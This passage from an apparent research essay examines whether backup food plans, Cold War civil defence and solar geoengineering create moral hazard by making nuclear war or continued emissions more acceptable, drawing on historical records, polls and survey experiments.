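The choice of weapons to eliminate is also hard to explain by fear of nuclear winter. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their medium-range land-based missiles. *Nuclear weapons*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that the treaty covered about 4 per cent of the world's warheads. In the same year the two sides deployed some 1,250 new strategic weapons, the long-range kind meant for each other's homelands. A government that mainly feared smoke from burning cities would probably have cut strategic weapons first.

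### Gorbachev's reasons

The best evidence that fear of nuclear winter restrained decisions is Gorbachev's own testimony. In Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), he recalled the Russian and American models of nuclear winter and said that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". He was speaking nine years after he left office, as the head of an environmental organisation, and the interviewer's question had invited him to connect nuclear weapons with the environment. The memory may still be accurate, but he gave other interviewers other reasons. He spoke to PBS about ending ideological confrontation and about overkill. He described showing Margaret Thatcher a diagram in December 1984 with 1,000 small squares, each representing a thousandth of the nuclear weapons, to show that the two arsenals could destroy mankind a thousand times over. That belief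 would be reason enough to want fewer weapons, even without the climate models.

Some Soviet scientists did have access to Gorbachev. In von Hippel and Kurokawa's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), the American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls discussing disarmament with a group of senior Soviet scientists before learning that two of them, Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, were advising Gorbachev. Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, credits Velikhov with great influence on the Soviet turn towards disarmament. An argument about the climate could therefore have reached Gorbachev, but so could any other argument the scientists favoured, and their access alone cannot show which one persuaded him.

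Economic pressure is a rival explanation. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and the price of oil, one of its main exports, collapsed in 1986. This would be a good reason to stop building weapons, but a weaker one for scrapping warheads the country had already paid for.

Diplomacy is another possible explanation for nuclear restraint. Détente produced limits on missiles in the 1970s, a decade before the theory of nuclear winter. The idea behind the INF Treaty was also older than the theory. In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which both sides would give up their medium-range missiles in Europe. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gennady Gerasimov, 1987* (1987), the Soviet spokesman explained why Moscow first refused the proposal and later accepted it. He said that Reagan had been talking tough and the Soviet side had thought its new missiles helped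 the military balance, but that in time both sides became wiser.

Three physicists, Scouras, Ice and Proper, reviewed the literature in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) and found no definitive evidence that the idea of nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms cuts of the late 1980s. They call some nuclear winter scientists' claim that it was a major factor particularly speculative. Ingram, in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), writes that there is strong evidence it influenced Reagan and Gorbachev when they met in 1985 and 1986. Both could be right, because the idea could have influenced the two leaders' thinking without significantly affecting the cuts.

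### What officials did with the theory

Records from the time do not settle the matter. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* reproduces a study in which the CIA admitted that it did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought. Scouras and colleagues recount that the political scientist Leon Goure told Congress in 1984 that he saw no public indication that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet strategy or civil defence. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that probably nobody would ever be certain what the Soviets understood about the climate effects, or how that understanding would influence them in a crisis. Weiler said much the same nearly forty years later.

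American officials mostly fitted the theory of nuclear winter to policies they already had. Badash's history *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* describes the Defense Department arguing that its arms build-up would prevent nuclear war, and so nuclear winter. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible" but also used it to justify his missile defence programme. Strategists did the same, according to the review essay *Nuclear strategy and nuclear winter*. Hawks took the theory as a reason for limited nuclear options and newer weapons, while doves took it as a reason for arms control or disarmament. If people's prior worldviews determine how they interpret a new danger, those worldviews will probably also determine how they judge a remedy for it.

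Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, draw on Badash and the later historians Paul Rubinson and Simone Turchetti to describe Pentagon and NATO officials who saw that research on nuclear winter could undermine nuclear strategy and played it down in public. NATO also stopped funding research on the effects of nuclear war. These officials presumably expected the fear to restrain somebody, since people rarely go to such trouble over an idea they think harmless. Even so, Malhotra and Jaworek find no evident effect on plans for using the weapons.

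They also describe a 1985 report by J. J. Gertler, an analyst at RAND, who explained why the fear might not make the world safer. If the Soviet Union bet that the United States would not dare to use nuclear weapons, it could attack America's allies with its larger conventional forces. Fear of nuclear winter would then have made nuclear weapons harder to use but war more likely, and such a war could still turn nuclear. By the same reasoning, a food plan might prevent a war by making famine less frightening and nuclear threats more credible. Few people would want to rely on that, but it means that even the sign of *h*, the change in the probability of war, is open to argument.

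*Nuclear Winter*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for civil defence planners, notes that both superpowers of the 1980s held at least a year's food reserve at all times, and that countries without reserves could be in trouble. If the prospect of hunger at home restrained the superpowers' leaders, it did so despite those reserves. A plan that added a second or third year of food would extend a reserve that already existed.

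### A danger that scientists still dispute

Leaders can also discount nuclear winter because scientists disagree about it. In the main scenario of the 1983 study, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month. Later models mostly predicted milder but still very serious effects. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) recounts that Edward Teller, a physicist who championed nuclear weapons, attacked the theory but conceded that nobody had ruled it out.

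The recent argument, which Scouras and colleagues summarise, is about a smaller war between India and Pakistan. One group had calculated that such a war would cool the planet by up to 1.6°C. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, simulated the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. The two groups disagree about how much burnable material the cities contain and whether the fires would grow into firestorms, which carry soot high enough to stay up for years. Researchers at a second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, then found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but it didn't last as long as the first group had calculated.

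Congress asked the National Academies to assess the evidence, and their June 2025 report concluded that too much remained uncertain to say how severe the effects would be. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that the scientists divide largely by employer, with those at universities and civilian agencies tending to expect severe cooling and those at the weapons laboratories tending to doubt it. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

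Doubt about the science makes a food plan less valuable, but it also reduces the moral hazard, because the plan cannot reduce a leader's fear of nuclear winter if the leader does not believe in it. Scouras and colleagues see little interest in the recent research among nuclear-armed governments. They also suspect that famine adds little to deterrence, since the immediate effects of a nuclear war are apocalyptic enough to deter. This supports Denkenberger's view that the moral hazard is small. Scouras and colleagues are not confident of it, however, and want research on how measures such as food stocks would affect deterrence before any government changes its policy.

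### Experiments on public opinion

Experiments avoid the main problem with the historical record, because the researcher decides who hears about nuclear winter. In January 2023 Ingram polled 3,000 people online, half in the United Kingdom and half in the United States. Half of each national sample first answered questions about nuclear winter and how people would die in a nuclear war, then looked for a minute at two infographics on the likely death toll. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized weapons over largely rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They rated possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

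| Support for a nuclear strike | Without infographics | With infographics | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 157 of 750 (20.9 per cent) | 135 of 750 (18.0 per cent) | −2.9 points | −14 per cent |
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1 per cent) | 131 of 750 (17.5 per cent) | −3.6 points | −17 per cent |
| Both | 315 of 1,500 (21.0 per cent) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7 per cent) | −3.3 points | −16 per cent |

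Ingram gives the relative falls as 13 and 16 per cent, which is about right, and says every statistic in the key findings is significant at the 95 per cent level. In a simple comparison of proportions, the fall is significant at that level for the two countries combined, but not for either country alone. Even the combined fall could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 percentage points.

Ingram also stresses that support fell by a third among Conservatives in the United Kingdom and Democrats in the United States, whose parties were then in power. Among Democrats it fell from 96 people to 66, while among all other Americans it rose from 62 to 65. Perhaps the infographics persuade only Democrats, but chance may explain much of the difference.

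Vasco Grilo, a critic of the poll, pointed out that one infographic gave deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, so participants may have been reacting to the explosions. This objection matters more for food plans. Ingram asked participants what had influenced them, and one possible answer was the wish to avoid killing civilians in other countries or causing a global famine. But the published report leaves out the replies, and Grilo suspects that the two groups did not differ much on that question. The preliminary questions may also have affected the results, because someone who has just spent a few minutes estimating how many people would die in a nuclear war might become more cautious without learning anything new.

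Other experiments suggest that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons depends heavily on circumstances. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory that was working on a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. For most of these people the nuclear taboo was evidently not absolute. This counts against Weiler's argument, because a food plan can't do much damage to a taboo that is already weak. But it also gives her some support, since people who weigh costs and benefits might become more willing to use the weapons if the costs fell.

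Later work reviewed in *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) points the same way. Sagan and Valentino found that more than half of Americans would prefer a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to a costly ground invasion. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery lowered support for bombing a city in that scenario by reminding people of the norms against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells lowered support for nuclear use by vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear blast.

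Public opinion would matter much less if officials ignored it. Smetana and colleagues tested its influence on 103 members of the UK parliament, 420 US government employees and 406 UK ones, who imagined advising their country's leader. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of troops and civilians with missiles and chemical weapons. Some participants read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent opposed it. Among the US employees, 57 per cent of those told that the public was in favour were likely to advise a nuclear strike, compared with 34 per cent of those told that it was opposed. The figures were 42 and 26 per cent among the UK employees, and 35 and 19 per cent among the parliamentarians. The difference among parliamentarians just missed statistical significance, probably because the sample was so small.

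Public opinion had less effect in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. The rise was only 9 to 11 points, and it was statistically significant only among the UK employees. This scenario is closer to Ingram's, which also concerned retaliation. Roughly, a swing of at least 66 points in public support moved the advisers by about 10 points, or one point for every six or seven. If that ratio held for small changes, the 3.3 points in Ingram's poll would move them by about half a point.

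### From learning of the danger to having a remedy

Even if the infographics reduced support for retaliation, and famine was the reason, it would not follow that backup food makes war more likely.

Few people know much about nuclear winter, so a plan for dealing with it can remove little fear. In Ingram's poll, 3.2 per cent of the British participants and 7.5 per cent of the Americans said they had a good understanding of it from recent media or culture. Slightly more remembered it from the 1980s. Most people would therefore hear about the danger and the remedy at the same time, and might well end up more cautious. The worry about moral hazard applies better to leaders and strategists who already know about nuclear winter, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on them.

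The last and hardest step is to infer from people's attitudes whether war becomes more likely. Ingram asked about retaliation after a nuclear attack, but a food plan would do most of its harm by making someone more willing to strike first, or to start a war that leads to a first strike. Willingness to retaliate may even help prevent a first strike, as Gertler's argument implies. Greater public willingness to retaliate could therefore raise the chance of war, lower it or leave it unchanged.

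Ingram's design would need only a few changes to test the first part of this chain. One group would read the scenario alone. A second would first learn that a nuclear war could starve billions of people. A third would learn the same and then read about a tested plan to feed most of them. To meet Grilo's objection, all three would see the same estimate of deaths from the explosions. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the shares of each group that support a nuclear strike, the part of the restraint that the plan undoes is

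(*s*₃ − *s*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Suppose that support matched Ingram's poll, at 21.0 per cent in the first group, which was told of neither the famine nor the plan, and 17.7 per cent in the second, which was told only of the famine. Support of about 19.4 per cent in the third group, which was told of both, would then mean that the plan had undone half of the effect of learning about the famine. Support above 21.0 per cent would mean that people who knew of both were more warlike than people who knew of neither. The researcher could also vary how well the plan is said to work, or tell half of the third group that the plan is for nuclear war and the other half that it is for any global crop failure. Weiler thinks this last difference is important.

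The experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group, compared with Ingram's 1,500, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a plan undid the whole 3.3 points. To have the same chance of detecting that a plan undid half, it would need about 8,900 in each group.

Such a study could show whether backup food changes what people say they would support, and by how much. It could not be used to estimate *h*, because nobody knows how to convert a point of public support into a probability of war. Participants would also read for only a few minutes, which cannot reproduce the slow weakening of norms that Weiler fears most. And a survey of a country's own citizens leaves out its enemies, who might see the country's sudden interest in feeding its population through a nuclear winter as a sign that it was preparing to start a nuclear war.

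## Civil defence: whether protection makes nuclear war more likely

Cold War governments argued for decades about whether protecting their own people looked like preparing to attack. Civil defence meant fallout shelters, plans to evacuate cities in a crisis, and stores of food and medicine for survivors. Critics said it would make nuclear war more likely. Supporters said it would save tens of millions of lives and maintain or strengthen deterrence. American agencies studied the subject with secret intelligence and elaborate models of attacks, but they spent most of that effort estimating how many people would die. They mainly offered opinions on whether protection would make anyone more willing to risk war.

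### How shelters could embolden leaders or alarm their enemies

One of the critics' fears was that civil defence would create moral hazard. A leader who expects most citizens to survive a war has less to lose from one, so may press harder in a crisis and be more likely to end up fighting. The worry is stronger here than with resilient foods, because shelters protect the people of the country whose leader is deciding whether to risk war.

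Critics also worried about how the adversary would react. Each superpower relied on the threat of retaliation to deter the other from striking first. A country that could protect its population would weaken that threat, and its rival might suspect that it was about to attack. Evacuation would be especially alarming because the rival could see it happening. According to the summary attached to Huntington's *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff*, part of a White House review in 1978, an American attack halfway through a Soviet evacuation would kill 30 million more people than one launched after the evacuation had finished. The evacuating government would also be under time pressure, because nobody knew whether it could keep its cities empty for more than about a month. Both sides would then have a reason to act early, even if neither felt any safer.

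A third fear was that a vigorous civil defence programme would lead people to think of nuclear war as survivable instead of unthinkable. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced by Atomic Archive, records this argument. Weiler fears the same normative adverse effect from food plans.

Supporters gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. Some called civil defence a form of insurance, which would matter if deterrence failed but would not affect whether it failed. Others said it would strengthen deterrence, because a president whose people were exposed might not dare to retaliate, and Moscow might guess this. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense*, written in support of President Reagan's programme, warned that unequal protection could persuade the Kremlin that it could attack and survive the response, and argued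 that equal protection would make war less likely.

People who made the second argument agreed with the critics about how protection affects leaders. The 1978 summary lists their assumptions, including that leaders who cannot protect their population will hesitate to act and that better Soviet protection would encourage Soviet risk-taking. Critics welcomed the same hesitation as restraint. The two sides disagreed about whether a bolder president would frighten Moscow into caution or provoke a war, and their answers depend on prior beliefs about how states respond to threats.

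### The American shelter programme of the early 1960s

President Kennedy took the insurance view. He told Congress in May 1961 that civil defence could not deter a nuclear attack, and justified it as protection against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident. In July, with the Soviet Union threatening Western access to Berlin, he asked for money to find shelter space in existing buildings and stock it with supplies. These were mostly fallout shelters, which keep out radiation but do little against blast. The 1978 summary puts the programme's budget for fiscal year 1962 at $550 million in 1979 prices, nearly five times the budget for 1974. It also states the assumption behind the insurance view, that civil defence neither strengthens nor weakens deterrence, but nobody had established that this was true.

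The crises of the Kennedy years cannot test whether civil defence makes war more likely. Kennedy expanded the shelter programme because war seemed closer, so shelters and danger would have increased together even if shelters had no effect on anybody's decisions. Officials had barely begun to stock the shelters when the Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962. Kennedy asked his civil defence chief, Steuart Pittman, what could be done for people within range of the missiles if the United States invaded Cuba, and was told that little could be done. This is slight evidence against a view reported in the 1978 summary, that civil defence had played no part in past crisis decisions. But Kennedy had many other reasons not to invade, and we cannot tell from one question what he would have done with better shelters.

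The Soviet reaction is no clearer. A Soviet text, translated by the RAND Corporation in 1965 and archived with the CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969), mocks American civil defence as completely ineffective during the crisis. If Soviet leaders believed this, they had no reason to see the shelters as preparation for a first strike. But the text was meant to praise Soviet civil defence by comparison, so it is weak evidence of what the leaders privately thought.

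The main scientific review of the period was Project Harbor. About 60 natural scientists, behavioural scientists and engineers worked on it for six weeks in the summer of 1963, according to *Civil Defense* (Wigner, 1998). They produced a report of more than 600 pages, which few people received. In 1967 the physicist Eugene Wigner led a smaller group that reviewed the subject again, and its most prominent finding was that civil defence was still technically feasible. Harbor's public summary, the National Research Council's *Civil Defense* (1964), has a chapter called "Acceptance and Impact". But the United States had never built shelters on the scale that critics feared, so the scientists could not observe how such a programme affected behaviour.

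### Soviet civil defence and the plan to empty American cities

By the mid-1970s the argument had turned to the Soviet Union, which had a larger programme under military control. Some Americans feared that Soviet leaders could evacuate their cities and then threaten the United States before it had evacuated its own. The NSSM 244 Ad Hoc Interagency Working Group's *Executive Summary of a Report*, written for the Ford administration, countered that the Soviet Union could not both evacuate its cities and surprise the United States, because an evacuation would undoubtedly put all American strategic forces on alert.

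The group also compared ways of protecting Americans. With no federal programme, about 80 million people would survive a large attack. Evacuation could raise this to between 180 and 200 million for about $215 million a year, given a week's warning. Blast shelters ready within minutes could save a similar number but would cost $1.8 billion a year. Evacuation, the cheaper option, was therefore also the one most likely to alarm an enemy during a crisis.

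Estimates of what Soviet civil defence could achieve differed enormously. The table combines figures from the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) with two studies summarised by Atomic Archive, one by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which advised the US government on arms control, and one by the aircraft maker Boeing. Boeing gave its results as shares of the population, which the table converts to numbers of people using a population of about 260 million.

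| Study | Soviet preparation and American attack | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | A few hours' warning or less | More than 50 million |
| CIA | A week or more to evacuate and build shelters | About half of casualties in the low tens of millions |
| Boeing | Full evacuation with hasty fallout shelters | About 5 million |
| Boeing | Full evacuation without fallout protection | About 21 million |
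| ACDA | Evacuation | 25 to 35 million |
| ACDA | Evacuation, with the United States targeting evacuees | About 50 million |
| ACDA | The same, using reserve weapons burst at ground level | 70 to 85 million |

For an evacuated population, the highest estimate is about seventeen times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from differing assumptions about what the Americans would aim at and whether evacuees could dig shelters in time. So these studies did not settle even the size of civil defence's direct benefit, which ought to be easier to estimate than its effect on the likelihood of war.

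None of these figures measures an effect on behaviour. The CIA explained that it had chosen to analyse economic damage and casualties because it could quantify them. It dealt with moral hazard in a sentence, saying it did not believe that existing civil defences would embolden Soviet leaders to expose their country to a higher risk of nuclear attack. It reasoned that the leaders could not be confident of how well the defences would work.

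Some evidence supported that judgement. The CIA found no sign that large Soviet cities had practised evacuation by actually moving people. Managers were putting new factories next to old ones, despite a policy of dispersing them, and many citizens did not take the programme seriously. A government that meant to gamble on its civil defences would probably have rehearsed more. This is good evidence that a mediocre programme had not made Soviet leaders overconfident, but we can learn little from it about how they would have behaved with an excellent one.

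The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, after a decade of faster work on civil defence. Someone who already believed that it planned to fight and win a nuclear war could cite the invasion as evidence that civil defence had made it bolder. But Soviet troops had also invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, before that work could have made much difference.

Inside the Carter administration, ACDA argued that any protection would be trivial compared with the destruction. Huntington expected it to add that survivors would envy the dead, and replied that this was for the survivors to decide. He admitted that everyone was guessing how much destruction there would be, but thought modest protection that might work was better than none. He favoured crisis relocation, a plan to evacuate cities that would cost about $1.6 billion over five years, compared with $700 million for carrying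 on as before.

The summary attached to his memo reports a more worrying possibility, that policymakers would believe they had protection they lacked. Unrealistic claims could then do more harm than the programme itself. Some officials thought the casualty estimates were dangerous because they might suggest that a nuclear war could be limited. The fear had some basis. T. K. Jones, who wrote the Boeing study and later joined Reagan's Defense Department, told the journalist Robert Scheer that everybody would survive if there were enough shovels to go around.

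In 1982, Reagan proposed a $4.2 billion, seven-year expansion of crisis relocation. Congress never fully funded it, many local governments refused to take part, and the government dropped the idea later in the decade. As a result, nobody learned how either superpower would have behaved if Americans could reliably evacuate their cities.

### The extra risk that would cancel the benefit

The casualty estimates can still show how large the effect on behaviour would have to be to cancel the benefit of protection. The next table applies the break-even formula to the midpoints of the 1978 survival estimates for the United States. It gives deaths as the share of the population that would be dead soon after a major attack.

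| Target of the Soviet attack | Deaths without evacuation | Deaths with evacuation | Deaths prevented | Break-even rise in probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the population itself | 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| The population, evacuated or not | 67.5 per cent | 40 per cent | 41 per cent | 69 per cent |
| The population, but only if it evacuates | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 20 per cent | 25 per cent |

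If the enemy ignored the evacuation, war would have to become twice as likely before the plan caused more American deaths than it prevented. If the enemy responded by targeting the evacuees, a 25% increase in the likelihood of war would be enough. An evacuation that alarmed the other side during a crisis could plausibly raise the likelihood that much, but the estimates don't show whether it would.

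Later deaths would lower the threshold further. ACDA complained that the White House review neglected what happened after the first 30 days, and Huntington replied that any account of that period would be 90 per cent conjecture. If hunger, disease or cold later killed half of the initial survivors in both cases, total deaths in the first row would be 75 per cent without evacuation and 62.5 per cent with it, and the break-even rise would fall from 100 to 20 per cent. Shelters would therefore be worth more to a country that could also feed people after they came out.

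### Countries with shelters for almost everyone

Switzerland has roughly as many shelter places as residents, and Finland has room for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Neither has become noticeably reckless, which is some evidence against the idea that shelters make a society casual about war. Switzerland considered acquiring nuclear weapons while it was building its shelters, but later abandoned the idea while keeping the shelters.

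The comparison with a nuclear power is badly confounded, however. Neither Switzerland nor Finland has nuclear weapons, so their leaders cannot start a nuclear war, however safe their populations feel. Both are small states near much stronger ones, which gives them good reasons to be cautious and to build shelters. Switzerland had been neutral for well over a century before it built nuclear shelters. Finland joined NATO in 2023, after decades of building shelters, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains that decision far better than the shelters do.

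Recent European programmes have the same problem. In 2018 Sweden sent every household a booklet on crisis and war, and it sent a new version in 2024. In 2025 the European Commission urged people to keep 72 hours of supplies. These programmes followed Russia's attacks on Ukraine, which would have changed opinions about war anyway. They also cover power cuts, storms and sabotage, so they resemble the general resilience that Weiler finds less worrying. Counting the households that store water can show whether people followed the advice, but not whether they or their leaders became more willing to fight.

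A government could learn more by posting the next booklet to randomly chosen districts a few weeks early and asking people in all districts how far they support taking military risks. This would show the booklet's effect on public opinion but not on the cabinet, because a country has only one cabinet and its ministers would know about the programme wherever they lived.

### Planning to limit a war after it has started

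The same difficulty applies to other ways of making nuclear war less destructive. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) warns that they might unintentionally make nuclear war more likely, because deterrence depends on the fear that any nuclear use could end in a holocaust. His main example is cutting arsenals. He says we often do not know whether such measures do good or harm overall.

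The argument that shelters make nuclear war more likely by giving leaders less to fear is awkward for critics of civil defence who favour disarmament, because smaller arsenals would also reduce that fear. They can reply that disarmament strengthens the norm against nuclear weapons while shelters weaken it. But that reply replaces the argument from risk compensation with one about effects on norms, which are harder to measure.

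Scouras also shows why experts could not detect a rise in the danger just by watching for it. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, 79 respondents estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and only 18 fell in the most common bracket, 1 to 9 per cent. People who disagree this much about the level of risk could not tell whether a programme had raised it by a quarter.

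*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl's 2023 guide for donors from Founders Pledge, nevertheless recommends more work on what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes. This work includes civil defence and backup food, along with hotlines between governments and research on stopping a small nuclear war from growing. Ruhl argues that the largest wars would do disproportionate damage and that accidents make it unrealistic to count on preventing every war forever. He estimates that such work receives at most a thirtieth of philanthropic spending on nuclear issues.

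The guide's first reply to the moral hazard objection is that wars can also start by accident or through unintended escalation, and people need protection from those too. This weakens the objection, but only partly. If all war were deliberate, it would have to become twice as likely to cancel the benefit of a programme that halved the damage. If half of the risk came from accidents that the programme did not affect, deliberate war would have to become three times as likely. But on the same assumption, a 50% increase in the likelihood of deliberate war would cancel the benefit of a programme that prevented a fifth of the damage. Leaders who feared war less might also take less trouble to prevent accidents.

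The second reply is that civil defence makes an attacker less sure of what an attack would achieve, and so perhaps less willing to launch one. A commenter objected that the political scientist Chris Blattman lists uncertainty among his five causes of war, as when both sides underestimate each other's resolve. Doubt about whether an attack would succeed can deter an attacker, but so can doubt about whether the enemy would fight back encourage one. Neither the guide nor the comment includes evidence about which effect is larger.

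Neither reply deals fully with plans to keep a nuclear war small. Backup food would leave an attacker's cities exposed to retaliation, but a leader who trusted a plan to limit the war might expect to lose very few cities. If Scouras is right that fear of escalation sustains deterrence, such plans should create the most moral hazard. Their benefit could also be very large, because stopping a war after a few explosions would prevent nearly all the damage of a full exchange. Despite his warning, Scouras praised the guide in his review for emphasising what happens after deterrence fails, and wrote that the United States and its allies had relied on deterrence for too long.

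Founders Pledge accepts that the concern about moral hazard is valid and says more research on controlling escalation could help answer it. For example, the organisers of a wargame could randomly give some teams good shelters or a trusted plan for ending the war, then compare how often teams with and without them used nuclear weapons. Unlike the casualty models of the 1970s, this would measure behaviour. Ruhl finds experimental wargames promising but doubts how well they represent real decisions. Players know that nobody will die, so they may treat a shelter very differently than a president who has to rely on one would.

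## Solar geoengineering: experiments on support for cutting emissions

Climate researchers have repeatedly told randomly chosen people that reflecting sunlight could cool the planet, then checked whether those people became less willing to cut emissions. Usually they did not, and in some experiments they became more willing. This is better evidence than anyone has on backup food or civil defence, where Cold War planners never tested whether shelters made leaders bolder. But nearly all the geoengineering experiments study members of the public, and critics also worry about governments and oil companies.

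### Why cooling might weaken emission cuts

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to spray sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it would form a thin haze. Volcanoes can produce the same effect naturally. Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1991, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the next two years. *The Geoengineering Put*, by the finance economists Hartzmark and Shue (2026), cites estimates that a full-scale programme would cost $10 billion to $20 billion a year, compared with roughly $1 trillion a year for moving to a low-carbon global economy.

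The haze would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would go on acidifying. If the spraying stopped, the haze would clear within a year or two and the warming it had offset would return quickly, which researchers call a termination shock. A world that used the haze to cool itself and stopped cutting emissions would therefore depend more and more on continuing to spray.

*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) quotes an early fear that solar geoengineering might "undercut human resolve to deal with the cause of the original problem". The report concludes that the relationship is too complex to predict the direction of any effect. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2023) still called it uncertain whether geoengineering would speed up or slow down emission cuts.

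The analogy with insurance is fairly close. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes Albert Lin's version, in which geoengineering research is the insurance policy, the government is the insurer and the public is the insured. People who know that the government has a backup may do less to cut their own emissions.

The break-even point is easier to picture than in the nuclear case. In Hartzmark and Shue's simplified climate model, each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 2.3°C. Suppose the concentration reached 512 parts per million, causing 2°C of warming, and a haze then cooled the planet by half a degree. A further 16 per cent rise in carbon dioxide, to 595 parts per million, would cancel that cooling. This would take 28 years at 3 parts per million a year, the rate they assume without a carbon tax. The real break-even point is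 lower, because the extra carbon would also acidify the oceans and make a termination shock worse. Even so, moral hazard would have to increase emissions greatly before the cooling did more harm than good.

### Telling the public about geoengineering

In the simplest experiments, some people read a text about geoengineering, and then everyone answers questions about climate policy. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024. All read how carbon emissions warm the planet. One group then read about cutting emissions, another about the risks and benefits of solar geoengineering, a third about both and a fourth about neither. People did learn from the geoengineering text, since about 70 per cent of those who saw it knew that some experts consider the method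 promising, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

Reading both texts raised support for eight climate policies, from a carbon tax to nuclear power, by only about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and that increase could be due to chance. Support seemed to rise a little more, by 0.12 standard deviations, among people who had not been very worried about global warming. They had more room to increase their support than people who already backed most of the policies.

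Beliefs changed more than support did. Readers of the geoengineering text became 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology would solve global warming without large emission cuts, and agreed 0.20 standard deviations more that failing to cut emissions now would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies. Moral hazard would predict the opposite. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statement nearly describes what they had just read.

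Wagner and Zizzamia have argued that opponents of geoengineering should use this reaction to draw attention to the climate problem instead of dismissing the idea as a moral hazard. The survey results offer some support for their argument on beliefs, but little on policy.

The way a text describes geoengineering can affect support for cutting emissions. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that some descriptions lowered Americans' support for emission cuts, among conservatives and others alike. According to Antoan and colleagues, support fell when the description was very optimistic and suggested that people would not have to do much more about climate change, but not when it was moderate. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report instead that support fell whatever the framing, though by varying amounts. If Antoan and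 colleagues are right, people relaxed because a text more or less told them they could, rather than reaching that conclusion on their own.

Other surveys have produced conflicting results. Fairbrother found in 2016 that information about geoengineering did not change what British people would pay in taxes on polluting energy. In 2021, Todd Cherry and other economists found that it raised support for a carbon tax among Americans with egalitarian and communitarian views. Austin and Converse, also in 2021, had Americans read a news article about geoengineering. Antoan and colleagues describe the result as no significant effect on commitment to cutting emissions, but *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) cites the same work as evidence that efforts increase. Because researchers classify the same study differently, a tally of studies for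 and against is not worth much.

### Choices that cost something

People can say they support a carbon tax without giving up any money, so some researchers have given people money to spend. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave €10 each to members of a German online panel in 2015. Participants could keep the money or buy carbon credits at €1 each, and each credit paid for a 50 kg cut in emissions.

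People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 credits on average. Those who had also read about geoengineering bought 4.6. A third group, who had read a longer text about future warming, bought 4.2. These differences could be due to chance. Merk and colleagues found a statistically significant rise, of about 0.8 credits, only after adjusting for education, moral attitudes and other characteristics. Antoan and colleagues object that this adjustment included some answers people gave after reading the texts, which can bias the result. The final sample of 658 also excludes almost half of the people who finished the experiment, most of them for finishing too fast.

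The unadjusted averages are a safer guide. Given their margins of error, the effect of the geoengineering text could be anywhere from a fall of 0.1 credits to a rise of 1.3. The rise is therefore doubtful, but a large fall is unlikely.

Of the people who read about geoengineering, 42 per cent told Merk and colleagues that they had become more alarmed about climate change, and 3 per cent that they had become less alarmed. Even people who thought the method would work, and so had most reason to relax, did not buy fewer credits. Merk and colleagues suspect that people saw geoengineering as a threat and bought credits to make it less likely. This would explain why people who opposed laboratory research on it tended to buy more, but it fits less well with the fact that people who accepted such research also bought more.

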